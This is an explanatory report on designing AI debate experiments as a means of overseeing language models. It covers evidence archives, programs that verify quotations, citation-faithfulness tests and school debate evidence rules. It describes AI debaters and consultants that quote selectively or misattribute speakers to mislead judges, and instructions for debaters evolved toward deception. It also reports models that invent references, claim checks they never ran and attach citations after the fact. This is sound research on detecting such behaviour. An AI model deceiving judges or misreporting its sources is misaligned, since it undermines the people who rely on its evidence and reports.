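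DeepDebater searches the three million cards because no model can read them all before a debate. One agent writes a query, and the software uses a standard formula called BM25 to rank the cards by how well their words match it. Other agents pick a card and write an argument around it, and a reviewing agent accepts the result or sends it back. The system may go through hundreds of cards for one argument. Roush and colleagues require every substantive claim to be traceable to a card, and their sample transcript prints each card in full below the argument that uses it.

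Five experienced debate coaches compared three arguments by the system with three by people. They rated how well each tag summarised its card on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the system 4.81 and the human authors 4.05. The sample is small, but the lower human score is a reason to be cautious about the archive. Students wrote the original tags to win rounds, so a designer who reuses such a collection shouldn't treat its tags as neutral descriptions of the sources.

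DeepDebater also won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases with a Gemini model as judge, and 80% when Claude judged the same transcripts. The reported figure for GPT-4.1 is 83%, which is odd because 20 rounds allow only multiples of 5%. These win rates can show that the system argues persuasively from its archive, but they can't measure judge accuracy, because whether a government should adopt some plan has no settled answer.

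The plan in the sample debate is a union of the United States, Canada and Mexico, modelled on the European Union. To show that the plan is needed, DeepDebater cites an article on organised crime by Marina Caparini, a researcher formerly at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Caparini describes organised crime as a worldwide threat, including to public health and the environment, and argues that fighting it takes international cooperation. The card is genuine, but DeepDebater presents it as direct proof that a North American union is necessary, which is far more than the passage supports.

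Touché, a series of shared research tasks on argumentation, set up a similar exercise in 2025 called retrieval-augmented debating. Competing systems answer a simulated opponent with arguments retrieved from a collection that the organisers supply. Using the same collection for every system makes them easier to compare. But if the collection lacks the best reply to an argument, every system will look weak on that point.

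### How the compiler can decide the outcome

In the COVID-19 debates, debaters most often tried to persuade the judge by presenting conflicting evidence. Two language models classified the arguments, and both labelled about two thirds of the debates as using this strategy. When debaters argue mainly by setting one document against another, whoever chose the documents has a lot of influence over who wins.

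An important document may be missing from the archive. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their archive affect which arguments the system can find, and that it may not find the strongest or most current evidence. A search engine usually returns its closest match even when nothing in the archive addresses the question, which may be why an article on global crime was used to support a North American union.

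To test for gaps, the designer can ask a specialist who hasn't seen the set to name the five best sources for each answer, then count how many are in it. The designer should also search for those sources with the debaters' own tool, using ordinary wording, to check that the debaters can find them. BM25 matches words rather than meanings, so a query about "deer collisions" could miss a study of "wildlife-vehicle accidents" that is in the archive. The designer can also remove the most-cited document and run the debate again. If the verdict changes, it depended on the compiler's decision to include that document.

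A set may also cover some countries much better than others. Policy debate topics usually have the United States as the main actor, and Roush and colleagues warn that the sources are skewed toward it too. This does little harm if the question is about the United States. On a broader question, the judge may mistake an American finding for a general one, and neither debater has reason to object if both have only American documents.

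The designer can record which country each document's data come from, then ask debaters the same question about another country. If debaters asked about speed limits in Sweden cite the same American counties without mentioning the difference, the set is too narrow for the general question. The designer can add Swedish studies or name the country in the question.

The facts in a frozen set also go out of date. The cards in OpenDebateEvidence end in 2022, so Roush and colleagues tell all their debating agents that it is 2022. This keeps the debaters roughly consistent with their evidence, but their model, GPT-4.1 mini, came out in 2025. It has probably learned about later events and may not always ignore them when told to. The judge and the answer key need the same pretend date. Otherwise a judge could follow the documents correctly and be marked wrong because the facts have since changed.

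Checking for this requires some questions whose answers changed after the cut-off. If the debaters mention the newer facts, they are drawing on memory in a debate that was meant to be closed. If they don't, the judge should reach the old answer, and the experimenter can see how many questions the delay affects. Rahman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by excluding claims that depended on a particular time. This is simpler, but it excludes many of the questions that people would want a debate to settle.

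The compiler can also make a weak case look stronger than it is. Rahman and colleagues found factual sources easily, but often had to search unreliable sites or look further down the results to find the misinformation they added for realism. This suggests that someone searching for the same claims would have seen less misinformation than the debaters did. People may see more of it on social media, but a pool built from search results can't show how much.

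Experimenters can reasonably add weak sources to test whether judges can resist a dishonest debater with plenty of sources, but it is misleading to present the resulting accuracy as what judges would achieve with evidence as it normally turns up. The judge sees a few citations from each debater and cannot tell that one chose from hundreds of similar studies while the other used the only three pages anybody could find.

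The designer can measure this effect by building two pools for each claim, one containing whatever the admission rule produces and one that adds the sources someone had to hunt for, then comparing judges' accuracy and confidence between them. Recording each document's search rank and how long it took to find takes little effort and lets readers see how hard the compiler worked for each side. The designer could also tell some judges how the pool was made, to see whether knowing this protects them.

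All these tests look for biases that the designer has already thought of. To catch others, a second person can build a new set for a sample of the questions, using the same written rule but without seeing the first set. The experimenter then runs the same debates on both sets, several times per question because language models' outputs vary from run to run. If the verdicts still differ between the two sets, the rule left too much to the compiler's judgment, and the experimenter should tighten it before running the rest of the debates.

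## Checking quotations by program

When the set of documents is fixed, a program can search it for any quotation a debater offers, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. This stops debaters from passing off invented quotations as real, but they can still mislead with real ones, so the design also needs an opponent who has read the same text.

### Debates over a hidden story

The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that the judge could not see. Each debater could write up to 150 words in each of three rounds, so the two together could write up to 900 words. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round.

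GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, played the debaters and the consultant. For each turn it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The figure for people without help comes from a separate test on 24 questions.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
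|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant for human judges, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters between rounds (p = 0.048). For model judges, debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it.

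Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by choosing from more or fewer versions of each argument. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. In these comparisons, a more persuasive debater faced an equally persuasive opponent, while a consultant had no opponent and addressed a judge who hadn't read the story.

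These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. In the researchers' trials with nothing hidden from the judge, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Debate has since helped on some tasks of that kind. In *VeRA* (2026), a single GPT-5.2 judge decided which proposed solutions to reasoning problems to accept, and 55.1% of those it accepted were correct. With debate, 92.5% were correct, but each solution took up to 25 model calls instead of one. That result doesn't show how newer models would do with a hidden story, where they would have to find and quote the right passages.

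### How the program checks a quotation

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier version of the tool, used when versions of Claude 2 debated the same kind of story. The debaters put tags around their quotations, and a "somewhat strict" pattern-matching check marked each one as verified or unverified. Quotations with small copying errors failed the check, as did invented ones.

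Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters to persuade the judge and the judge to pick the correct answer. During training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the questions and answers alone stayed at about 67%. The debaters could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant.

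The version that Khan and colleagues used works as follows:

1. The debater writes an argument and puts tags around each passage it claims to quote from the story.
2. The program converts the tagged words to lower case and removes the punctuation. It does the same to the story.
3. It searches the story for an exact match.
4. If it finds one, it marks the quotation as verified. If not, it marks the quotation as unverified.
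5. It leaves everything outside the tags alone, including words in ordinary quotation marks.

The opponent sees these marks in the next round, and the judge sees them in the transcript. On the human judges' screens, verified quotations appeared in green and unverified ones in yellow. A debater can get a quotation into the transcript unchecked by leaving off the tags, so the model judges were told not to trust words that had only quotation marks around them.

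The check also influenced which arguments reached the judge. The program marked the quotations in all 16 versions of an argument before the other copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had been told not to trust unverified quotations, chose among them. This selection probably removed many copying errors. The debaters were also told that unverified quotations would count against them.

Stronger debaters used more verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, according to an estimate that counted a quotation as invented if it was more than seven words long and shared no phrasing with the story.

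When too few versions of an argument met the word limit, the experimenters' software sometimes shortened one that was too long. If the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the quotation tag there so that the checking program could still check the remaining words. The program could therefore verify a quotation that was missing its ending.

### Where exact matching goes wrong

Suppose a character in a story says, "I never said he took the money", and the debaters disagree about whether she accused him. The table shows how the program would treat several quotations of that sentence if the debater tagged each one.

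| Tagged words | Mark | Is it fair to the source? |
|---|---|---|
| "I never said he took the money" | Verified | Yes |
| "he took the money" | Verified | No, it turns a denial into an accusation |
| "I never took the money" | Unverified | No, it makes the sentence about her own conduct |
| "I never said that he took the money" | Unverified | Yes, apart from one added word |
| "She denied saying he took the money" | Unverified | Yes, as a paraphrase |

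The program rejects the third quotation because the debater has joined words that are not next to each other in the story. It accepts the second because those four words appear together. A debater can avoid the problem with the last quotation by paraphrasing without tags, but then the program can't help the judge decide whether the paraphrase is fair.

Some errors depend on how the programmer implements the search. If the program compares characters and ignores where words begin, it will also verify "ever said he took the money", because "never" contains "ever". Removing punctuation can turn a question into a statement. This may not matter much in fiction, but it can change the numbers in a scientific paper. If a study of deer collisions reports a fall of 3.1% and a debater quotes it as 31%, the program will verify the quotation, because both figures become "31" without punctuation.

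### Quotations without arguments

To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which the models could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy.

The researchers say arguments alone did poorly because they make it easier for a model defending the wrong answer to lie. When the model can only quote, it has to find real passages that seem to support a false answer, and these may be scarce. Letting it explain the passages helps it make a stronger case from them.

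They kept the arguments anyway, because debates with both arguments and quotations are more natural for people to read. Arguments can also add context, since a short quotation may not show who is speaking or when, and an honest debater may need a sentence to correct a false impression. The test used only a model judge, so it can't show whether people would also do better with quotations alone.

### Selective quotation

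A debater can quote selectively by copying the source accurately but leaving out words or passages that would change the judge's mind. In a simple case, the debater shortens "I never said he took the money" to "he took the money", which a judge could detect by seeing the full sentence. Selective quotation is harder to detect when the missing evidence is elsewhere in the story.

In one consultancy that Khan and colleagues published, the question was why nobody in a small town knew a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star system. The consultant argued that he was using a false name, and quoted a postal worker and the police, who had never heard of him. It left out a line in which a character mentions travelling for centuries and visiting every habitable star system.

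The judge guessed the truth and asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the text didn't suggest the townspeople knew of such a visitor, which didn't answer the question. The judge chose the false name with 55% confidence.

Questioning sometimes exposes a false claim. Another consultant claimed that a senator had reprimanded a character called Conners. When the judge asked for the passage, the consultant could produce only lines about the senator's secretary and admitted that it was inferring the rest. The judge rejected the claim with 85% confidence. The judge knew what to ask for because the false answer described a specific event. Without such an event, a judge cannot easily tell a consultant that is hiding contrary evidence from an honest one that has none. Judges' failure to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 74%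 of the wrong verdicts in consultancies.

An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage. In one debate, the wrong answer was that a boy called Eddie taught his friend Teena about isotopes during a hike. The debater defending it quoted Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. The opponent replied that Eddie gave this explanation over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is.

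The quotation alone did not prove that they were at dinner. But the other debater, who had the same text, did not deny it and argued instead that Teena's learning went beyond one dinner conversation. The judge picked the correct answer with 85% confidence. This resembles the photograph game, in which a player gives up a claim that the opponent could disprove.

This remedy doesn't cover quotations that first appear in the last of the three rounds, because both debaters write at the same time and neither can reply afterward. In the debate about Teena, the debater defending the wrong answer introduced a new quotation in the last round, about a dream Eddie had described. This was in line with the debaters' instructions, which were to keep introducing new quotations. A designer could ban new quotations from the last round, or add a short reply in which each side may address only the other's final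 evidence.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

The human judges were wrong after 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, 161 times in all. These rates imply that roughly 60 of the errors came after debates. Khan and colleagues read all 161 transcripts and assigned each error one or more causes.

In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater defending the correct answer chose its quotations poorly. Often it left out a passage from the story that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26%, that debater failed to respond properly to the opponent. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked important evidence.

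These figures suggest that an opponent makes the decisive passage less likely to stay hidden, but only if the opponent can find it. Better debaters should therefore make fewer of the most common errors. They would help less with the 26% of cases where the correct answer was hard to show with quotations. For 14%, the answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text.

This can happen even when the story is clear, as one consultancy shows. The question was how an agency in the story prevents crime, and the wrong answer was brain implants. The consultant was defending the correct answer, and a model judge asked it for evidence that would rule implants out. The consultant could only list the treatments the story mentions and point out that implants were not among them. This persuaded the human judge, who gave the correct answer 95% confidence, but a more sceptical judge could reasonably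 have wanted to search the story.

### How much judges trust the marks

Partway through the project, the researchers surveyed their 21 human judges. Of the 16 who replied, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations when deciding. This is sensible when everything else in the transcript is only the debater's word. But a misleading quotation can then badly distort the decision, particularly if the judge thinks "verified" means more than it does.

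One human judge seems to have made this mistake. The judge had to decide what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, and Paul replies that he is looking for meat. The narrator then says that he himself is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. One debater quoted the narrator's reply as Paul's. The other objected, but kept repeating Paul's remark about meat without the words that showed who had said it.

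The judge was unsure who had said what, but leaned towards the wrong answer at 55%, partly because the interface had highlighted the whole passage about tourists as a genuine quotation. The highlighting showed only that the words were in the story. A quotation of about sixteen words, containing the narrator's question and the start of Paul's answer, would have helped the judge work out who was speaking. Replacing the label "verified" with "these words appear in the story" might also help.

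Model judges had the opposite problem and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. In debates on 150 questions, Khan and colleagues changed the marks on one side's quotations, either removing them or replacing "verified" with "unverified". With the original instructions, this hardly affected the judge's accuracy, so the judge was apparently ignoring the marks. They then explained the marks more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. Accuracy was then high when the wrong side's quotations were unverified and low when the correct side's were.

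The new instructions made the judge pay attention to the marks, but they also made the program's mistakes more harmful. If an honest debater copies a decisive passage with one word wrong, a judge who follows the instructions will discount it. In the final human test, unverified quotations from the honest side contributed to none of the wrong verdicts in debates and 3% of those in consultancies. These figures are probably low partly because GPT-4-Turbo copies accurately, and a designer using weaker debaters should expect more wrong verdicts of this kind.

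One of Radhakrishnan's published transcripts shows how badly the marks can mislead. The question is where a man called Dan took an alien called Blote, and the correct answer is a prison. The debater arguing for a time-machine factory has several verified quotations. In one, Dan tells Blote that a company called Time, Incorporated makes time machines. In another, Blote remarks on arrival that the machines have a bar-type construction.

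Dan was apparently lying, and the bars were apparently the prison's. The quotations are genuine, but they record a lie and a mistake. The other debater quotes Dan saying that this is where people "do time". That passage is the best evidence for the correct answer, but the program marked it as unverified. A judge who strictly followed the marks would have had good reason to choose the factory.

An honest debater can misuse a quotation too. In another of these transcripts, the side with the correct answer quotes one line about a character laughing as evidence that he was amused at two different moments. The line probably occurs only once in the story, but the program verifies it both times.

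### Improving the check

The simplest way to avoid copying errors is to have debaters select text instead of retyping it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people quoted the story by highlighting it on a screen. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, calls these selections "certified quotes" and says they give the judge some ground truth. A model could do something similar by giving the first and last words of a passage and letting the program insert the whole passage.

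The program could also accept approximate matches, but this is risky if it then shows the debater's version. Dropping one word from "I never said he took the money" gives "I said he took the money", which keeps six of the seven words and reverses the meaning. A program that accepted anything at least 85% similar, counting each missing word as one error, would allow this. It would be safer to find the closest passage and show the judge the original wording. The judge would then see the "never" even if a dishonest debater had dropped it, and an honest debater would not be penalized for a small slip.

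The program could also show the whole sentence around each quotation, and perhaps the sentences before and after it. This would expose most clipped quotations and help settle disputes over who is speaking, though it would reveal more of the story and use up some of the word limit. For factual documents, the program should keep decimal points and minus signs. It should match whole words and check anything in ordinary quotation marks, even if the debater hasn't tagged it.

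Before running any debates, a designer can test the program on a few dozen quotations, some accurate and others miscopied, clipped or spliced together. The designer can then change the marks in finished debates, as Khan and colleagues did, to see whether the judge pays attention to them. Neither test shows whether a debater has left out an important passage. To find that out, somebody has to read the full source and note which passages each side should have quoted.

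In more recent work, Rahman and colleagues had debaters tag their own evidence and told model judges without an assigned background to assess how credible the cited sources were and to question unclear claims. These instructions address credibility, which exact matching can't check, but the judge must still decide how far to trust the debater's account of each source.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns models trained on feedback from an AI judge, takes a stricter approach to mathematics. One set of instructions tells the judge to reject any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, and warns that the cited results may not exist. Nobody in the debate can search or run code. The rule works without a quotation checker because a proof can be written out in full, but historical claims and experimental results cannot be proved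 this way.

Other researchers kept the hidden story and tried to make the debaters more persuasive. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran tournaments between sets of instructions for debaters, discarding the losers and writing variations on the winners. In one run of 20 generations, instructions based on rational argument led until the last two, when instructions based on deception overtook them. In another run, judges tended to be more accurate when debaters used the instructions that won most often, so winning did not generally depend on misleading the judge. Still, a designer who trains debaters to win should read their quotations throughout training, because the program will keep verifying genuine passages even if the selection becomes misleading.

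Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They leave open how well the method would work when debaters must quote from a large body of published research.

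## Citing sources so that claims can be checked

A program can match a quotation only if someone specifies which text to search. If the evidence is thousands of documents or the open web, the debater has to say where the passage is, and someone has to fetch and read it. Until then, the reference is self-reported evidence.

### Invented links and claimed checks

Language models invent references, even when they can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions a New York lawyer who was punished in 2023 for filing a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and research agents. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if the archive had a copy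 and as invented if it had none.

By this test, between 3% and 13% of each system's links were invented. The highest rate came from the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. For four OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any link that failed, so these models may have been composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high, because a real page that went offline before the archive saved it would count as invented.

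A debater can also claim to have checked something when it hasn't. In the deer case, Debater B might write, "I searched three databases and found no such study." The judge can't see whether B searched. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, mention earlier research showing that the written reasoning of two models trained to search didn't always match the searches they ran or the information they retrieved.

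A debater may check its links and still cite broken ones. Rao and colleagues gave several models a tool that tests links. With it, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced their share of broken links from between 4.9% and 16.0% to under 1%, although a more detailed breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also ran the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links didn't work, and 48 invented ones remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Since that model could have truthfully told a judge that it had checked its links, it is safer to show the judge the tool's result for each link than the debater's account of it.

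Some systems write a claim first and look for a source afterwards. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared this with citing while writing. In one condition, ChatGPT read five passages and cited them in its answer. In the other, it answered from memory, and a program then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. Both sets of answers contained nearly the same share of the expected facts (40.4% and 38.3%), but the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of the sentences in the first condition and 26.7% in the second. The sentences written from memory were often correct, but no retrieved passage was close enough to serve as a source.

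Debaters, too, usually look for evidence after they have a position, because the experimenter assigns them an answer first. This isn't dishonest if the source they find supports the claim, but it means the judge shouldn't read a citation as the reason the debater holds its position.

### Support for a claim and the origin of a claim

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

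Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents contains the answer, Berlin. If the model takes the answer from that document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer and then found a document that supports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, though the reader sees the same words in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call answering first and finding a citation later *post-rationalization*. A model that looks only for matching words might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't support the answer.

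Faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical, so researchers test for faithfulness by changing the documents. Khan and Bhuyan gave a model five passages and had it end each sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, though the article about Ledger was still there.

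Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from this model by rewarding correct final answers, and none was clearly more faithful than the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

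Wallat and colleagues had reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations, using the same kind of test on a much larger model. Khan and Bhuyan object that a raw rate can mislead unless researchers also measure how often the model cites the passage without the added words. In one version of their own test, they added words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, but all of the answers did so without the added words, so the high rate does not show that the added words caused the citations.

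The improved test can still wrongly pass or fail a model. It will pass a model that answers from memory but keeps citing the right article. It may also fail a model that had some reason to cite the altered passage, because the added words come from the answer and make the passage slightly relevant.

For most purposes, a debate needs correct citations more than faithful ones. If a study shows that collisions with deer fell, it doesn't matter to the judge whether Debater A learned this from the study or already knew it. Faithfulness matters when debaters describe their own work, for example by saying that they compared all the studies in the file. It also matters to an experimenter who wants to know whether debaters are using the documents or their memories. The experimenter can test this by removing a cited document and running the debate again. If the debater makes the same claim but cites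 a different source, the claim probably didn't come from the first one.

### Citation recall and precision

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early attempts to train language models to back their answers with quoted sources. Gao and colleagues point out that both relied on commercial search engines and closed models, and that such research depended mostly on human ratings, which are expensive and hard to reproduce. Training on ratings can also encourage selective quotation, because the rater sees only the passages the model chose.

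Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It divides the source documents into passages of 100 words and the answer into sentences, each with up to three citations. For a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*, let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the passages together imply the sentence, and 0 if they don't.

- *Citation recall* is 1 for a sentence that has at least one citation and for which φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its sentences.
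- *Citation precision* is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not by itself support the sentence *s* (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) and the other citations together do (φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1).

For example, a debater might write a speech of ten sentences with 14 citations.

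| Sentences | What they cite | Supported sentences | Citations | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | One passage each, which supports the sentence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One | Two passages, either of which would be enough | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One | One passage that supports it and two unrelated ones | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One | Three passages that don't support it, even together | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
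| **Total: ten** | | **8** | **14** | **9** |

Recall is 8/10, or 0.8, and precision is 9/14, or about 0.64. Both citations in the second row count toward precision, even though the debater needed only one. Gao and colleagues allow this because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice, and readers may find the extra ones helpful. If only necessary citations counted, precision would be 8/14, or about 0.57.

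A poor answer can still get a high citation score. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying out the first passage it retrieved and citing it, so they score fluency and correctness separately. A debater could likewise score 1.0 on both measures with ten well-sourced sentences that have little to do with the question, or with four favourable studies and no mention of an unfavourable fifth. These scores are useful for finding unsupported claims, but rewarding debaters for high scores alone would encourage them to stick to claims that are easy to support.

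### How a program decides whether a passage supports a sentence

ALCE computes φ with an *entailment model*, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. For recall, it joins all the passages cited for a sentence and runs the model once. For precision, it tests each passage alone and, if one fails, tests whether the remaining passages together support the sentence.

The model agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the model can't recognise partial support. Suppose a debater writes that collisions fell in at least two of three counties, and cites three reports that each show a fall in a different county. No single report proves the sentence, but any two do. By ALCE's definition each report is irrelevant, since the other two are enough without it. The sentence has a recall of 1,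 yet all three citations score 0 for precision. The people who checked ALCE's scores accepted partial support, so under their rules all three would have counted.

The automatic scores also become less reliable when someone uses them to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. On one dataset, this raised the automatic score from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human raters rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so about half the apparent gain was real. Training a debater on the automatic score would optimize for that score much more strongly than choosing among four answers does, so a designer who does this should have people check a sample of the citations throughout training.

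Newer research often uses a general language model with written instructions instead. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the model checks whether a sentence without a citation makes a factual claim. If it does, the sentence scores 0 for recall. Introductory phrases and summaries of claims already cited are exempt. This suits debate, where many sentences are argument or reply. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s precision test is more lenient than ALCE's, because a passage passes if it supports some of the sentence's key points.

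Differences in how citation precision is defined can change the results a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares ALCE's precision metric with a revised version on the same outputs. In one test, GPT-3.5 scored 39.5% on ALCE's version and 72.3% on the revised one. Precision figures from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same definition.

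### How well current systems cite

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program paired every sentence with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows five of the models.

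| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A judge who opens a link and finds a page on the right topic has learned very little about whether the claim is true. The link is worse than no link if it makes the judge more confident anyway.

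The last column may be too pessimistic. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the language model's verdict was uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the source may not have been meant to support.

More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the models' sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. If the reports also became longer, with more sentences before each link, the scoring method could account for part of the drop.

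An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found a similarly wide range. In August 2025, a team led by Salesforce researchers put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems and measured *citation accuracy*, the share of citations in which the source supports the sentence. This measure is simpler than ALCE's precision because it judges each source alone. GPT-5 scored 31.4% with ordinary web search and 79.1% in deep research mode.

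These numbers are less certain than they look. A language model judged whether sources supported claims in about 80,000 cases, and on a sample of 100, its judgements correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Gemini's citation accuracy is also 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text.

Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile. Its deep research answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate. Yet 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any listed source, which leaves well under one supported relevant statement per answer. Both figures could be right if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the researchers counted as irrelevant, but that would be strange.

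Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes an easier task, set by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

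Gizmodo's headline *AI Search Engines Invent Sources for ~60% of Queries, Study Finds* overstates the result, because the failures included wrong details as well as invented sources. The test is also old, and it measured whether a tool could trace a given passage to its source, whereas a debater has to find a passage that supports a given claim.

In all these tests, the systems were answering questions, not defending an assigned answer. A debater told to win has more reason to stretch what a source says, though it also faces an opponent who can object. Designers therefore can't use these results to predict how often debaters will misuse sources, but the results do show that it is unsafe to assume a model's citations are sound.

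### Evidence rules in competitive debate

School debating leagues have long had to deal with competitors who want to win and judges who can't look everything up. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), an American rulebook, has detailed rules for Congressional Debate, in which students argue over mock legislation. The rules define evidence as material from a specific, identifiable source and treat anything else as the student's opinion and "not evidence".

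Speakers must give the author's surname and the year aloud. They must also have a written citation that gives the author's qualifications and, where the source provides them, the author's full name and the date, title, publication, page number and web address. Paraphrases must meet the same standard of accuracy as quotations.

An opponent can ask for the original, and the speaker must produce it within two speeches. A copy of the page is enough if it comes with the pages before and after. The most serious violations include:

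- *distortion*, which means adding or removing words so that the author's conclusion changes, for example by deleting "not";
- *non-existent evidence*, which includes a real source that doesn't contain the cited text, and one that the debater has but refuses to show;
- a *straw argument*, which means presenting a position as the author's own when the author raised it only to criticise it.

NCFCA, a Christian debate league in the United States, requires evidence to include some of its context from the start. Its *Debate Definitions* defines a piece of evidence as an exact excerpt, the text around it (such as the rest of the paragraph) and a complete citation. An older version of the league's rules, NCFCA (2024), gives changing "might" to "will" as an example of distortion. Exact matching would catch this change in a quotation, but not in a debater's paraphrase.

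Most of these rules would work for language models. A program can enforce the rules on full citations, altered words and missing text. Straw arguments are harder to detect because someone has to read the surrounding passage, but an opponent with access to that passage can point them out.

The rule on sharing sources should be stricter for models than for student debaters. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025 November Competition Rules Minutes* (2025), a committee discussed whether students should produce evidence up front or only on request, and how each option might affect fairness and the running of rounds. It postponed the decision to gather more feedback. A language model can supply the text in almost no time, so the opponent should always get it immediately. The judge can see the passage and its context without getting the whole document. Sharing the whole document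 with the judge would remove the information asymmetry that some experiments depend on.

The same minutes say that students may use AI for research but may not cite its output as evidence. Debating models need this rule too. Otherwise a debater could have another model write a helpful summary and cite it as a source.

As an exception, the National Speech & Debate Association manual accepts published handbooks of debate evidence as original sources, so a debater may not have to produce the article that a handbook quotes. This exception would be risky because no check would catch an error in the handbook. A designer who uses an archive of debate evidence, as Roush and colleagues did, should check the excerpts against the original publications where possible.

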